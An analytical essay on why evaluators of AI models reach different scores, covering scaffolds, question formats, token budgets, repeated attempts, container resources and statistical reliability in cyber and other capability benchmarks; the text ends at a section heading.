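Evaluators can now ask a strong model to write a scaffold for a weaker one, then repeat the process to see how much the result varies. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave eight "builder" models, one of them at four levels of effort, a small sample of questions with answers. The builders wrote and revised scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, and the researchers then tested the scaffolds on the full set of 3,900 questions. All the questions were about theory of mind, meaning what characters in a story know, want or believe.

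GPT-5.4-mini averaged 0.488 without a scaffold and 0.763 over 57 runs with automatically built scaffolds. All 57 runs beat the baseline. The best scored 0.912, below the 0.939 from a scaffold that people designed.

Repeated builds with the same builder and the same software had an average standard deviation of 0.036. That is small compared with the gain, but in the most variable set-up the best and worst builds differed by 0.201. The choice of builder mattered more. Scaffolds built by GPT-5.5 averaged 0.875, and those built by Grok-0.1 averaged 0.563. So two evaluators who each had a model build a scaffold would get similar scores if they used the same builder, but could get very different scores if they used different ones.

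High scores from such scaffolds don't always show what the target model can do. Just over half of the scaffolds included ordinary code that worked out some of the answers using fixed rules. On one of the four question sets, the code could find so much of the pattern that GPT-5.5's scaffolds scored 100%. These rule-based scaffolds also caused the largest differences between repeated builds, because one mistake in a rule could change the answers to hundreds of questions.

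In a dangerous capability evaluation, whether to count a scaffold's help depends on where that help comes from. If the scaffold contains a ready-made exploit for the test's target, the result is weak evidence of the model's own ability. But if a strong model can write a general hacking scaffold for a weak one, an attacker could use it to do the same, and an evaluator who tested the weak model alone would underestimate the threat.

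### Prompts and question formats

The joint exercises showed that prompt wording can change scores by several points. A test's question format can change them at least as much. The best recent data on this come from safety benchmarks, which measure how a model behaves, such as whether it is biased or refuses harmless requests, rather than whether it could do something dangerous.

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, compared multiple-choice questions with the same questions without the answer options. Measured safety changed by about 5 to 20 points:

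| Test | Open-ended compared with multiple-choice |
|---|---|
| Social bias | 4.8 points higher |
| Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) | 19.6 points higher |
| General knowledge | 9.2 points lower |

The last row is a knowledge test that Gringras included for comparison, and it is the closest of the three to a capability evaluation. The result fits what US AISI saw in 2024, when o1 and most other models did worse on DNA questions without answer options. If a developer uses multiple-choice questions on virology and an outside tester uses open ones, a gap of this size wouldn't mean either had made a mistake.

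The two formats also had different graders: a program extracted the multiple-choice answers, while a language model judged the open ones. The gap therefore includes any difference between the graders, and Gringras attributes it to the whole measuring procedure, not to a change in the model. A check on the grading supports this caution, since marking refusals by keyword search would have created, reversed or overstated four of five findings.

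The main part of the study graded about 60,000 answers from six models on four safety benchmarks, with direct prompts and with three scaffolds. ReAct and a multi-agent scaffold each changed the average by less than one point. The third scaffold, map-reduce, lowered measured safety by 7.3 points. It splits a question into pieces, sends them to separate copies of the model and combines their replies. The splitting usually dropped the answer options, so the copies answered an open question and the final step had to match their replies to an option the copies had never seen. Much of the apparent effect of the scaffold may therefore have been another effect of the question format.

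The average also hides large differences between models. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's measured safety by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. An evaluator who tested only one of these models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other. Gringras used Opus 4.6 to build most of the test software, which is a reason for someone else to repeat the study, although the map-reduce finding holds up without that model.

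### Do stronger models need less scaffolding?

Evaluators might hope that scaffolds will matter less as models improve, since a capable model should be able to recover from a clumsy tool or plan its own work. Starace registered this as a prediction. The table gives the gap in percentage points between each model's best and worst scaffold, leaving out the attempts that hit the fault in Anthropic's service:

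| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

On the easier questions, the prediction holds for the three Claude models, which are listed from weakest to strongest. On the harder questions, the strongest Claude model had the largest gap. The problems with ReAct's tools and the missing attempts also affect these numbers, so the results are better evidence that the prediction isn't a general rule than that the opposite is true. GPT-5.5 had very little gap at either difficulty level.

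In Qian and colleagues' study, scaffolds from the same five builders raised GPT-5.4-mini's average score by 0.262 and the stronger Gemini-3.5-flash's by only 0.110. This seems to support the prediction, but Gemini gained less overall because it had less room to improve. It was already close to the maximum on one question set and strong on two others, and scaffolds slightly lowered its score on two of these three sets. On the set where both models started at about 0.5, Gemini gained 0.42 and GPT-5.4-mini gained 0.39.

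ARC-AGI-3 is the most direct counterexample, because Astra, the stronger model, lost more from a scaffold that discarded earlier context. Keeping the reasoning and using compaction closed about 29% of the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's score and 100%. The Provider Adapter closed 96% of the corresponding gap for Astra at maximum effort. The comparison is rough because OpenAI ran Sol on the public games, while ARC Prize ran Astra on games it keeps off the public web.

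Stronger models probably need less help with formatting, parsing and simple planning. But they can also make better use of memory and tools, so a poor scaffold reduces their performance more. Dangerous capability evaluations are most useful on tasks at the edge of what a model can do, where a strong model's score can still vary a lot with the scaffold.

### A shared scaffold or the best one for each model?

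Evaluators disagree about whether to give every model the same scaffold or build the best one they can for each. ARC Prize originally insisted on a shared scaffold because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the scaffold's designers. It also believes that a truly general AI should succeed with a minimal interface. The Decoder reports that in one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-crafted scaffold scored 97.1% on a game the scaffold's designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

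A shared scaffold also rules out unequal tuning as a cause of score differences, which must then come from the models or from how well each suits the scaffold. Evaluators who build best-effort scaffolds seldom put equal effort into each model. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its time-horizon study and did less for the rest. A trend across models can then partly reflect how much work the evaluator put into each one.

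OpenAI counters that a generic scaffold isn't neutral. It trains its models to keep their private reasoning and runs them that way in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, so a test that deletes the reasoning measures a version of the model that few people use. OpenAI says it has seen low scores on public benchmarks for this reason before. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* also reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize had reached OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Claude's interface already offered. If it had, the two companies' models were tested under different conditions despite using the same scaffold.

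OpenAI also had a commercial reason to prefer the higher score. In a dangerous capability evaluation, a developer may instead prefer a lower score, because a weak scaffold can keep a model it wants to release below a threshold. A developer's objection to an outsider's scaffold is therefore more credible when accepting the objection would raise the measured danger than when it would lower it.

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, has proposed a compromise. He rules out scaffolds that were built for the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that every customer can use. He concedes that settings would then differ between companies, but thinks that's acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize's policy now allows both kinds of test and labels the results separately, since it regards them as answers to different questions.

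For dangerous capabilities, the choice of scaffold should depend on what the evaluator wants to conclude. Evaluators who want to rank models or track progress should use a shared scaffold. To conclude that a model is below a threshold, an evaluator needs the best scaffold they can build, because an attacker could use a good one. An evaluator who has time for only a little extra work could follow Starace's suggestion and run one alternative scaffold, which would at least show whether the result is sensitive to the scaffold.

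Chollet's rule needs some adjustment for hacking. It would rightly exclude a scaffold with the locations of a benchmark's flags built in. But real attackers build tools for particular targets, so a scaffold specialized for, say, attacking browsers is a fair test of what a model could do for them, provided its designers haven't already found the flaw for it. Provider-specific features are another problem, because ARC Prize can't read the reasoning that the Provider Adapter carries forward, and an evaluator who used the same feature in a hacking test would have less evidence for checking whether the model had cheated.

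## How much do tokens, attempts and time change the result?

Two evaluators who use the same scaffold can still give a model different chances to succeed. One may allow ten attempts at each task and the other only one. They may also set different limits on tokens, hours or computer memory.

### From one attempt to ten

If a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it fails all k of them with probability (1 − p)^k. Its chance of succeeding at least once is therefore:

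Pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. An evaluator who allows one attempt and another who allows ten would report very different scores for it, even though they agree about its chance of success per attempt.

Applying the same formula to a whole benchmark's Pass@1 usually gives the wrong Pass@10. In December 2024, US AISI and UK AISI reported that the new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 29.8% on Cybench by Pass@1 and 35.0% by Pass@10. With p = 0.298, the formula gives a Pass@10 of 97%.

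The formula describes a single task, and Cybench's 40 tasks were far from equally hard for the model. Its 400 attempts included 119 successes, spread like this:

| Number of tasks | Successes in ten attempts |
|---|---|
| 8 | 10 |
| 3 | 7 to 9 |
| 3 | 14 in total across the three |
| 26 | 0 |

Extra attempts can't help on tasks the model always solves, and they didn't help on the 26 it never solved. They helped only on a handful of tasks that it solved on some attempts but not others.

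If a model's average Pass@1 is 29.8%, its average Pass@10 could be anywhere from 29.8%, if it always solves some tasks and never solves the others, to 97%, if every task is equally hard. Readers therefore cannot compare one evaluator's Pass@1 with another's Pass@10 from the averages alone. If they have the number of successes on each task, they can work out what the second evaluator would probably have found with fewer attempts. For example, o1 solved one of the Cybench tasks only once in ten attempts, so an evaluator who stopped after five would have had an even chance of missing it.

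The effect of more attempts is harder to predict. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt has about a 60% chance of failing ten times in a row, but would almost certainly succeed at least once in 100 attempts. Ten failures therefore don't rule out a capability that a patient attacker could use.

Pass@10 suits an attacker who can keep trying, but Pass@1 is more realistic if the first failure sets off an alarm, because the attacker may not get nine more attempts.

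### How hacking scores grow with tokens

Evaluators used to assume that a bigger token budget would change little, because models that got stuck tended to stay stuck. In the international exercise of July 2025, for example, doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, reports that the assumption began to fail with models released in November 2025. AISI and Irregular each tested newer and older models on some of their own private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both condensed older parts of the record so that long attempts could continue.

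In AISI's tests, models' success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Going from 25 to 50 million tokens would help about as much as going from 1 to 2 million, but would take 25 times as many extra tokens. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million. Newer models kept improving at high budgets, while older ones gained less.

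*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger set of AISI results, covering ten models and 71 hacking tasks with five attempts per task, again with up to 50 million tokens. All ten models were reportedly still improving at the token limit, but the bar for this was low. A model counted as still improving if its success rate over the last doubling of tokens rose at a rate of at least one percentage point per tenfold increase. With 355 attempts per model, two successes during that doubling are enough. The curves hadn't gone flat, but the remaining gains may have been small.

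The evidence of large gains is better for long attacks. UK AISI found that raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens improved performance on its two simulated networks by up to 59%, and performance didn't level off. McFadyen and colleagues later found that three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens on The Last Ones. The oldest model had stalled early, and the newest, Mythos Preview, had levelled off after completing most of the attack on average.

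Long attacks need more tokens because there is more work to do. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the time that skilled people need for a task with the fewest tokens any agent used to solve it, across 78 hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. Tokens rose with human time to the power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. There was a lot of variation around this trend. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those are the tasks that determine a strong model's time horizon:

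| 80% time horizon on AISI's hacking tasks | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One recent model | About 40 minutes | About 4 hours |
| Best current models | About 2 hours | About 14 hours |

The budget also changes the apparent speed of progress. Using the lower limit, AISI had estimated that cyber time horizons double every 4.7 months. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at the higher limit. If that factor applied to the earlier estimate, the doubling time would be about 2.9 months. Two evaluators running the same tasks on the same models could disagree this much about the pace of progress because of their budgets alone.

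UK AISI keeps the low limit when it tracks trends because, without it, models succeed so often that the institute can't calculate a horizon. Its tasks aren't long enough to show where the models would start to fail. For the same reason, the 14-hour figure is probably less reliable than the 2-hour one.

### One long attempt or ten short ones

McFadyen and colleagues also tested six models on five benchmarks outside hacking. They compared scores at the largest budget that published tests typically use with scores at a much larger one. They then asked whether a fixed total of tokens does more good in one long attempt or in ten short ones:

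| Benchmark | Typical and larger budget | Gain in points | One long attempt | Ten short attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (12 hard maths problems) | 1M → 10M | 11.7 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 → 5M | 11.9 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 7.3M → 10M | 1.3 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16M → 30M | 0.3 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
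| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 → 10M | 0.3 | 50.1% | 78.4% |

The two software benchmarks seem insensitive to the token limit partly because the budgets in published tests can already be generous. AISI reports a gain of about 25% on them when the budget rises from 1 to 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, by contrast, every model had levelled off within 16,000 tokens. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program or testing an exploit. If so, a tight budget would distort hacking tests more than tests of medical or biological advice.

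Ten short attempts beat one long one on average in every row, but the ten counted as a success if any of them contained a right answer. This scoring is fair for exploits, because a user can see whether one works, but less fair for expert questions, where a user may not be able to tell which answer is right. The advantage also shrank in newer models. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

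Splitting a token budget across several attempts can hide a model's ability to complete a long attack. No model that AISI tested finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who divided 100 million tokens into ten attempts of 10 million would presumably have recorded ten failures. A single attempt with all 100 million might have succeeded.

"Attempt" can also mean a submission within one run. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit repeatedly, and in one condition told them whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. AISI's hacking agents also received feedback on whether they had succeeded. This is realistic, because an attacker can usually see whether a break-in worked. However, an evaluator who accepts only one submission would measure a lower score.

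McFadyen and colleagues kept reasoning effort high throughout, so their results can't show how much of a gain depends on that setting. In ARC Prize's tests of GPT-6 Astra, higher reasoning effort changed the results a lot with one scaffold and hardly at all with the other.

### What $300 buys

Epoch AI has published mathematics results under both a strict budget and a loose one. Its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 68 conjectures that Paul Erdős posed or popularised, all unsolved in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The model gets one attempt per problem, which ends after $300 of spending or 72 hours of working time.

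A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Every failed attempt ran out of budget, so the benchmark measures what these models could do for $300, and they may be able to do more with a larger budget.

Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and varying agent set-ups. Across all its attempts, Astra solved five problems at least once:

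| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 (solved in the benchmark run) | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 (solved in the benchmark run) | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Each solution to the three additional problems cost more than $300, so the benchmark's limit would have stopped them all. The two problems in the official score were solved every time, but repeating the $300 attempts might never have solved the other three. Here the budget per attempt seems to have mattered more than the number of attempts, although the changes to the set-up may also have helped.

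Returns diminished steeply. All the attempts cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run, so spending about 11 times as much solved two and a half times as many problems. Another 172 attempts on the remaining problems solved none of them.

The $300 limit probably constrained Astra more than the 72-hour limit. Its two benchmark solutions cost about $15 per hour of work, and at that rate it would reach $300 in about 20 hours. A cheaper or slower model might reach the time limit first. A dollar limit also allows different numbers of tokens for different models, and more tokens each time a company cuts its prices.

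Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) argue in *FrontierMath Erdős* that fixed budgets and a fixed list of problems are needed because companies announce their successes without saying how many problems they tried or what they spent. Similar omissions weaken claims about vulnerabilities, since a report that a model broke into a hardened browser is stronger evidence of capability if it took one attempt than if it took a thousand.

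The benchmark will get harder to repeat fairly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many in OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. Later models may be trained on these proofs, so Epoch AI plans to compare models only on problems still open at their training cutoffs.

### Memory, processors and the clock

Agent tests usually run each attempt in a container, an isolated environment with its own share of a computer's memory and processing power. The evaluator sets a guaranteed share and a hard limit, and the system kills any container that exceeds its memory limit. If the two settings are equal, a brief spike in memory use can end an attempt that was going well.

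Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes how the company noticed this problem. Its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard, and up to 6% of tasks were failing because of faults in the containers. Anthropic reran the benchmark with six levels of resources and kept the Claude model, scaffold and tasks the same:

| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Effect on the score |
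|---|---|---|
| Exactly the benchmark's specification | 5.8% | Baseline |
| Three times the specification | 2.1% | Within the range of chance |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Providing up to three times the specified resources mostly prevented crashes, and the score hardly changed because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond three times, the score rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6. The model could now use approaches that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages or running heavy tests.

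Resource limits can also favour one model over another. In one statistics task, some models start by installing standard data-science tools, and under tight limits the container runs out of memory before they write any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and succeed. Anthropic found that the effect went in the same direction across several Claude models, though its size varied, and hasn't rigorously tested other companies' models. On SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks that need less memory, five times the baseline memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. These were all coding tests, but a hacking agent that compiles large programs or cracks passwords would presumably run into the same limits.

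When a test has a time limit, the result also depends on how fast the company's servers respond. If they are slow, an agent with a one-hour limit gets through fewer steps. Anthropic has noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, probably because of traffic, but hasn't measured the effect. A developer can reserve hardware for its tests, which outside evaluators can't easily do, so an outside evaluator may get a lower score just because of slower service.

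Terminal-Bench's maintainers have since used Anthropic's method to reset the limits in version 4.0. Every task now has an eight-hour limit, which leading models rarely reach, though Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes did. It used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, so a time limit puts models that use more tokens at a disadvantage.

Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leads smaller than 3 points unless the set-ups match. Irregular's scores for GPT-5.6 Sol changed by one to six points between two publications, so hardware or slow service could plausibly explain some of those changes.

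### When the budget decides the verdict

In its March post, AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If success grows with the logarithm of the budget, as AISI found, each doubling adds about 5.4 points. Suppose that a developer has set its threshold at 20%:

| Tokens per attempt | Success rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
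| 2 million | 5% | Below |
| 10 million | 17.5% | Below |
| 20 million | 23% | Crossed |
| 50 million | 30% | Crossed |

The curve crosses the threshold at about 14 million tokens, so evaluators with budgets of 10 million and 20 million tokens would reach opposite conclusions even if neither made a mistake.

UK AISI based its conclusion that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks largely on the attempts in which the model finished The Last Ones. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the institute would probably have seen no complete attacks and had much less reason to reach that conclusion.

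### Rules for choosing a budget

One rule is to spend about as much on a model's attempt as a person would cost for the same task. US AISI and UK AISI spent far less than that in 2024 and warned that their results might understate what the models could do. The Last Ones would take an expert 20 hours, which would cost $2,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. AISI's most expensive attempts with 50 million tokens cost under $60, so an attempt with twice the tokens might cost under $120. The human-cost rule would allow at least 16 times more. The rule is easy to explain, but it depends on estimates of human time, and a reasonable budget for replacing an employee may have little to do with what an attacker would pay.

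A second rule is to set the evaluation budget to what the attacker could spend. McFadyen and colleagues note that scores at high budgets show what well-resourced groups could achieve, while scores at low budgets show how accessible a capability is to everyone else. This rule fits dangerous capability evaluation best, because many thresholds already specify a type of attacker, such as a novice or a well-resourced team. But someone has to estimate that attacker's budget, and the estimate goes out of date as tokens get cheaper. An attack that only a government could afford when a model is released may be affordable for a criminal a year later.

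Evaluators could also raise the budget until the score stops rising. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model still solves new tasks as its tokens increase. Once the score plateaus, evaluators no longer need to argue about which budget is right, at least for that scaffold. But in AISI's hacking tests, most scores were still rising at the largest budgets, so an evaluator could use a very large budget without finding a plateau. A plateau may also reflect a time limit or poor memory handling instead of the model's limit.

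Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It is high at tiny budgets, where almost no attempts succeed, then falls, and rises again when extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that will fail anyway. AISI suggests that evaluators can use the lowest point to decide where to stop. That point is useful for estimating what an attack would cost, but it can understate what a model can do. On the invented curve above, the cost per success is lowest at about 3 million tokens, where the model succeeds only about 8% of the time. An evaluator who stopped there would report "below" for a model that crosses the 20% threshold with five times the budget.

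For comparing models over time, using the same limit for every model matters more than the exact limit. McFadyen and colleagues recommend testing models over the same wide range of budgets, because newer models pull ahead most at large budgets. Publishing the whole curve of success against budget would let readers apply whichever rule suits their question. It takes little extra work, since a long run already records when each success occurred. Yet of the 61 published sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked for their five non-cyber benchmarks, 42 didn't even state a token budget.

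## How much of a disagreement is chance, and how can the rest be divided up?

Scaffolds, prompts and budgets can all change a score, but two evaluators can also get different results by chance alone. The 2024 joint tests of o1 are a good case for estimating how much chance can explain, because one institute ranked o1 above the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the other ranked it below, and US AISI published a result for every task.

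### Could luck explain the opposite rankings of o1?

On Cybench, o1 solved 18 of the 40 tasks at least once in ten attempts, and the new Sonnet solved 14. o1 solved every task that Sonnet solved, so the models differed on four tasks, all in o1's favour. A sign test uses only these four, because tasks that both models solved or both failed don't help to decide which is better. If neither model were better, each of the four would be equally likely to go to either one, and the chance of all four going the same way (the p-value) would be 2 × (½)⁴, or 0.125. This is well above the usual 5% threshold, and o1 would have had to win six tasks to none to meet it.

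The UK result takes more guesswork because the December report doesn't say how many tasks were rated for technical non-experts. On those tasks, o1 scored 79% and the new Sonnet 90%. The technical report on the new Sonnet (US AISI, 2024) lists 29 such tasks for the November round. The December round probably had 29 too, since that is the only total between 20 and 38 for which whole numbers of solved tasks (23 and 26) round to both scores.

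A standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a measurement, and a gap of less than about two standard errors is within the normal range of luck. The UK gap of three tasks is about 1.1 standard errors, and luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about 27% of the time. UK AISI published no full table of results by task, so a sign test can't be run on the actual results. Even in the best case for a real difference, where Sonnet solved three tasks that o1 failed and o1 solved none that Sonnet failed, the test would give a p-value of 0.25.

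Chance can easily change a Pass@10 score. On "my first pwnie", one of the tasks behind the UK gap, Sonnet succeeded once in ten attempts and o1 failed all ten. If o1 also had a 10% chance of success on each attempt, it would still fail all ten about 35% of the time.

Neither result is good evidence that one model was the better hacker, so the opposite rankings are compatible with no real difference between them. Luck is a slightly worse explanation for the two results together. Suppose the models differed on exactly seven tasks, with o1 winning all four in the US test and Sonnet winning all three in the UK test. If the choice of test had no bearing on which model won, the wins would divide between the tests this way about one time in 35. That figure exaggerates the case against luck, because Sonnet was chosen for this comparison only because it scored highest of the reference models in the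 UK test, and the top scorer in a small test has usually been a bit lucky. Still, three of o1's four wins were in cryptography, so the choice of tasks probably contributed to the disagreement.

The tests were too small to settle the matter. An evaluator who compares the two models' totals would need about 200 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap between success rates of 80% and 90%.

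### Luck over attempts and luck over tasks

The sign test treats the 40 Cybench tasks as a sample from a larger pool of similar tasks. The answer is different if we consider only those 40. On the cryptography task "Permuted", o1 succeeded in all ten attempts and the new Sonnet in none. Two equally able models would produce a split this extreme in about one of 92,000 such comparisons, so o1 could do this task and Sonnet, with the scaffold it had, could not. It is unclear whether o1 would also lead on 40 new tasks.

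*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the wider universe of similar questions. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of their work, two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Evaluators often report one percentage without making clear which they mean.

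The difference between the two is large for hacking tests. In November 2024 the new Sonnet succeeded in 26.5% of its Cybench attempts. It always solved eight tasks, sometimes solved five and never solved the other 27. From those per-task results, the standard error is:

| What the evaluator wants to know | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Sonnet's success rate on these 40 tasks | 0.8 points |
| Sonnet's success rate on similar tasks in general | 6.6 points |

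If two evaluators each ran these 40 tasks ten times, their averages would typically differ by about one point. If each drew a separate set of 40 tasks from the same pool, their averages would typically differ by about nine points, even with the same scaffold and budget. More attempts per task would hardly reduce that gap, because about 87% of the variation in Sonnet's results was between tasks and only 13% was between attempts at the same task.

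The smaller standard error also makes it possible to check whether a repeat measurement differs from the first by more than luck would explain. In December, US AISI measured the new Sonnet on the same tasks again and got 29.8%. The rise of 3.3 points is nearly three times what luck over attempts would normally produce, and luck alone should produce a change that large less than 1% of the time. Even allowing for this being the largest change among four models, something other than luck was probably involved, as the four models' shared improvement on "back-to-the-past" had already suggested.

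### What the error bars leave out

In 2024, US AISI and UK AISI calculated their error bars by dividing the standard deviation of a model's results across the N tasks by √(N − 1). For o1 on Cybench, this gave 45% ± 8. All 40 results came from one scaffold. A different scaffold might have shifted many of them together, and the size of that shift can't be estimated from the spread between tasks. The institutes warned that their error bars didn't reflect how much the results might change with a different agent design.

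A bigger benchmark makes the effect of scaffolds easier to miss. With 400 tasks of the same kind, o1's error bar would shrink from 8 points to about 2.5, but a new scaffold could move the score as much as before. A reader who took the error bar as the whole uncertainty would then treat a five-point gap between two evaluators as a real disagreement about the model, when it might come entirely from their scaffolds.

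### Splitting a score into its parts

Exams raise a similar problem, because a pupil's mark depends on the questions and the examiner as well as on the pupil. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, deals with it by estimating how much each source contributes to the variation in marks. Hardy and colleagues apply it to AI agents. In simplified form, they treat each result as a sum:

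result = average + model + task + scaffold + (model × task) + (model × scaffold) + (task × scaffold) + remainder

The "task" part is how hard a task is for models in general, and the "scaffold" part is how much a scaffold helps models in general. Neither changes the ranking of models that face the same tasks with the same scaffold. The parts with a multiplication sign are interactions. For example, the model × scaffold part is the extra help a particular scaffold gives a particular model, which can change a ranking. The remainder is whatever the other parts don't explain, including luck.

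The method then estimates the variance V of each part, meaning how widely it varies. The reliability of a ranking of models is:

reliability = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × task)/n + V(model × scaffold)/s + V(remainder)/(n × s)]

Here n is the number of tasks and s the number of scaffolds. Reliability runs from 0 to 1. It is the squared correlation between the scores an evaluator gets and the scores the models would get if they could be averaged over every relevant task and scaffold. As n grows without limit, two of the terms vanish and leave a ceiling:

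reliability → V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × scaffold)/s]

Suppose that V(model) is 1 and V(model × scaffold) is 0.5. The ceiling is 1/1.5, or 0.67, with one scaffold, and 1/(1 + 0.5/3), or 0.86, with three. To fill in the rest of the table, take V(model × task) as 1 and V(remainder) as 3.3, the value that Hardy and colleagues' type of model assumes:

| Tasks | One scaffold | Three scaffolds |
|---|---|---|
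| 40 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| 400 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Unlimited | 0.67 | 0.86 |

In this example, 40 tasks with three scaffolds (120 runs per model) give a more reliable ranking than 400 tasks with one.

These numbers can be used to estimate how often evaluators would disagree. Suppose two evaluators each use one scaffold of their own and have unlimited tasks, and that the variation follows a bell curve. Their scores would have a correlation of 0.67, and they would rank two randomly chosen models in opposite orders about 27% of the time, even if neither made a mistake. If each used three scaffolds, that would fall to about 17%.

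### What agent benchmarks show

Hardy and colleagues estimated these variances for 22 agent benchmarks. Nine came from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of results run by a group at Princeton, and the ranges below cover those nine:

| Question | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Which combination of model and scaffold is better? | 0.94 to 0.99 |
| Which model is better, whatever the scaffold? | 0.15 to 0.84 |
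| Do two scaffolds rank the models alike? | 0.15 to 0.85 |

The first row is high because the scaffold counts there as part of what the evaluator is measuring. That suits a company choosing a finished product. The second row is the relevant one for dangerous capability evaluations, which are normally about the model because an attacker may use a different scaffold.

On the same bell-curve assumption, the third row means that two scaffolds would put a random pair of models in opposite orders about 18% of the time on the most consistent benchmark, CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing the results of scientific papers), and 45% of the time on the least consistent, Online Mind2Web (using websites). Random ordering would give 50%. The interval for Online Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577, though, so its true consistency may be much higher.

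Unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.097 on any of these benchmarks, and on Online Mind2Web only from 0.148 to 0.153. Spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one helped more, raising the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. Hardy and colleagues' average estimates, put into the formula, suggest that also using three scaffolds would raise it to about 0.88. Fourteen tasks from each benchmark would give a reliability of about 0.71 for roughly $8,100, compared with $47,000 for the full set. An institute that wants to rank models by hacking ability might therefore learn more from several small, varied suites than from one large one.

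Hardy and colleagues also estimated each source's share of the total variation in individual results, using a simpler statistical method:

| Source | Share of variation | Can it reorder models tested under the same conditions? |
|---|---|---|
| Task difficulty | 33% | No |
| Benchmark | 26% | No |
| Remainder, including luck | 24% | Yes |
| Task × scaffold | 5% | No |
| Model | 3% | This is what a ranking measures |
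| Benchmark × scaffold | 3% | No |
| Scaffold | 2% | No |
| Benchmark × model | 2% | Yes |
| Benchmark × model × scaffold | 1% | Yes |
| Model × scaffold | 1% | Yes |
| Task × model | Under 1% | Yes |

The model's small share matters less than it seems to, because averaging over many tasks shrinks the remainder. The factors in the rows marked "No" are harmless only for rankings. A verdict usually compares one model's score with a fixed threshold, so a scaffold that helps every model, or a harder set of tasks, can change the verdict. Hardy and colleagues found that scores were substantially less reliable than rankings on every benchmark.

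In their main estimates, replacing an average scaffold with one that is one standard deviation better would raise a 50% success rate to about 69%. Improving the model by one standard deviation would have about the same effect. The range for the scaffold estimate is wide, from 51% to 85%.

Gringras tried a similar analysis on safety benchmarks, with five models, four scaffolds and four benchmarks. The projected reliability for a larger design of eight scaffolds and 12 benchmarks was 0.51, but the interval ran from 0 to 0.88, so the data couldn't distinguish a useless ranking from a very good one. About 59% of the variation came from models doing well on some benchmarks and badly on others, and four benchmarks are evidently too few to estimate that precisely.

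### How far do these figures apply to dangerous capabilities?

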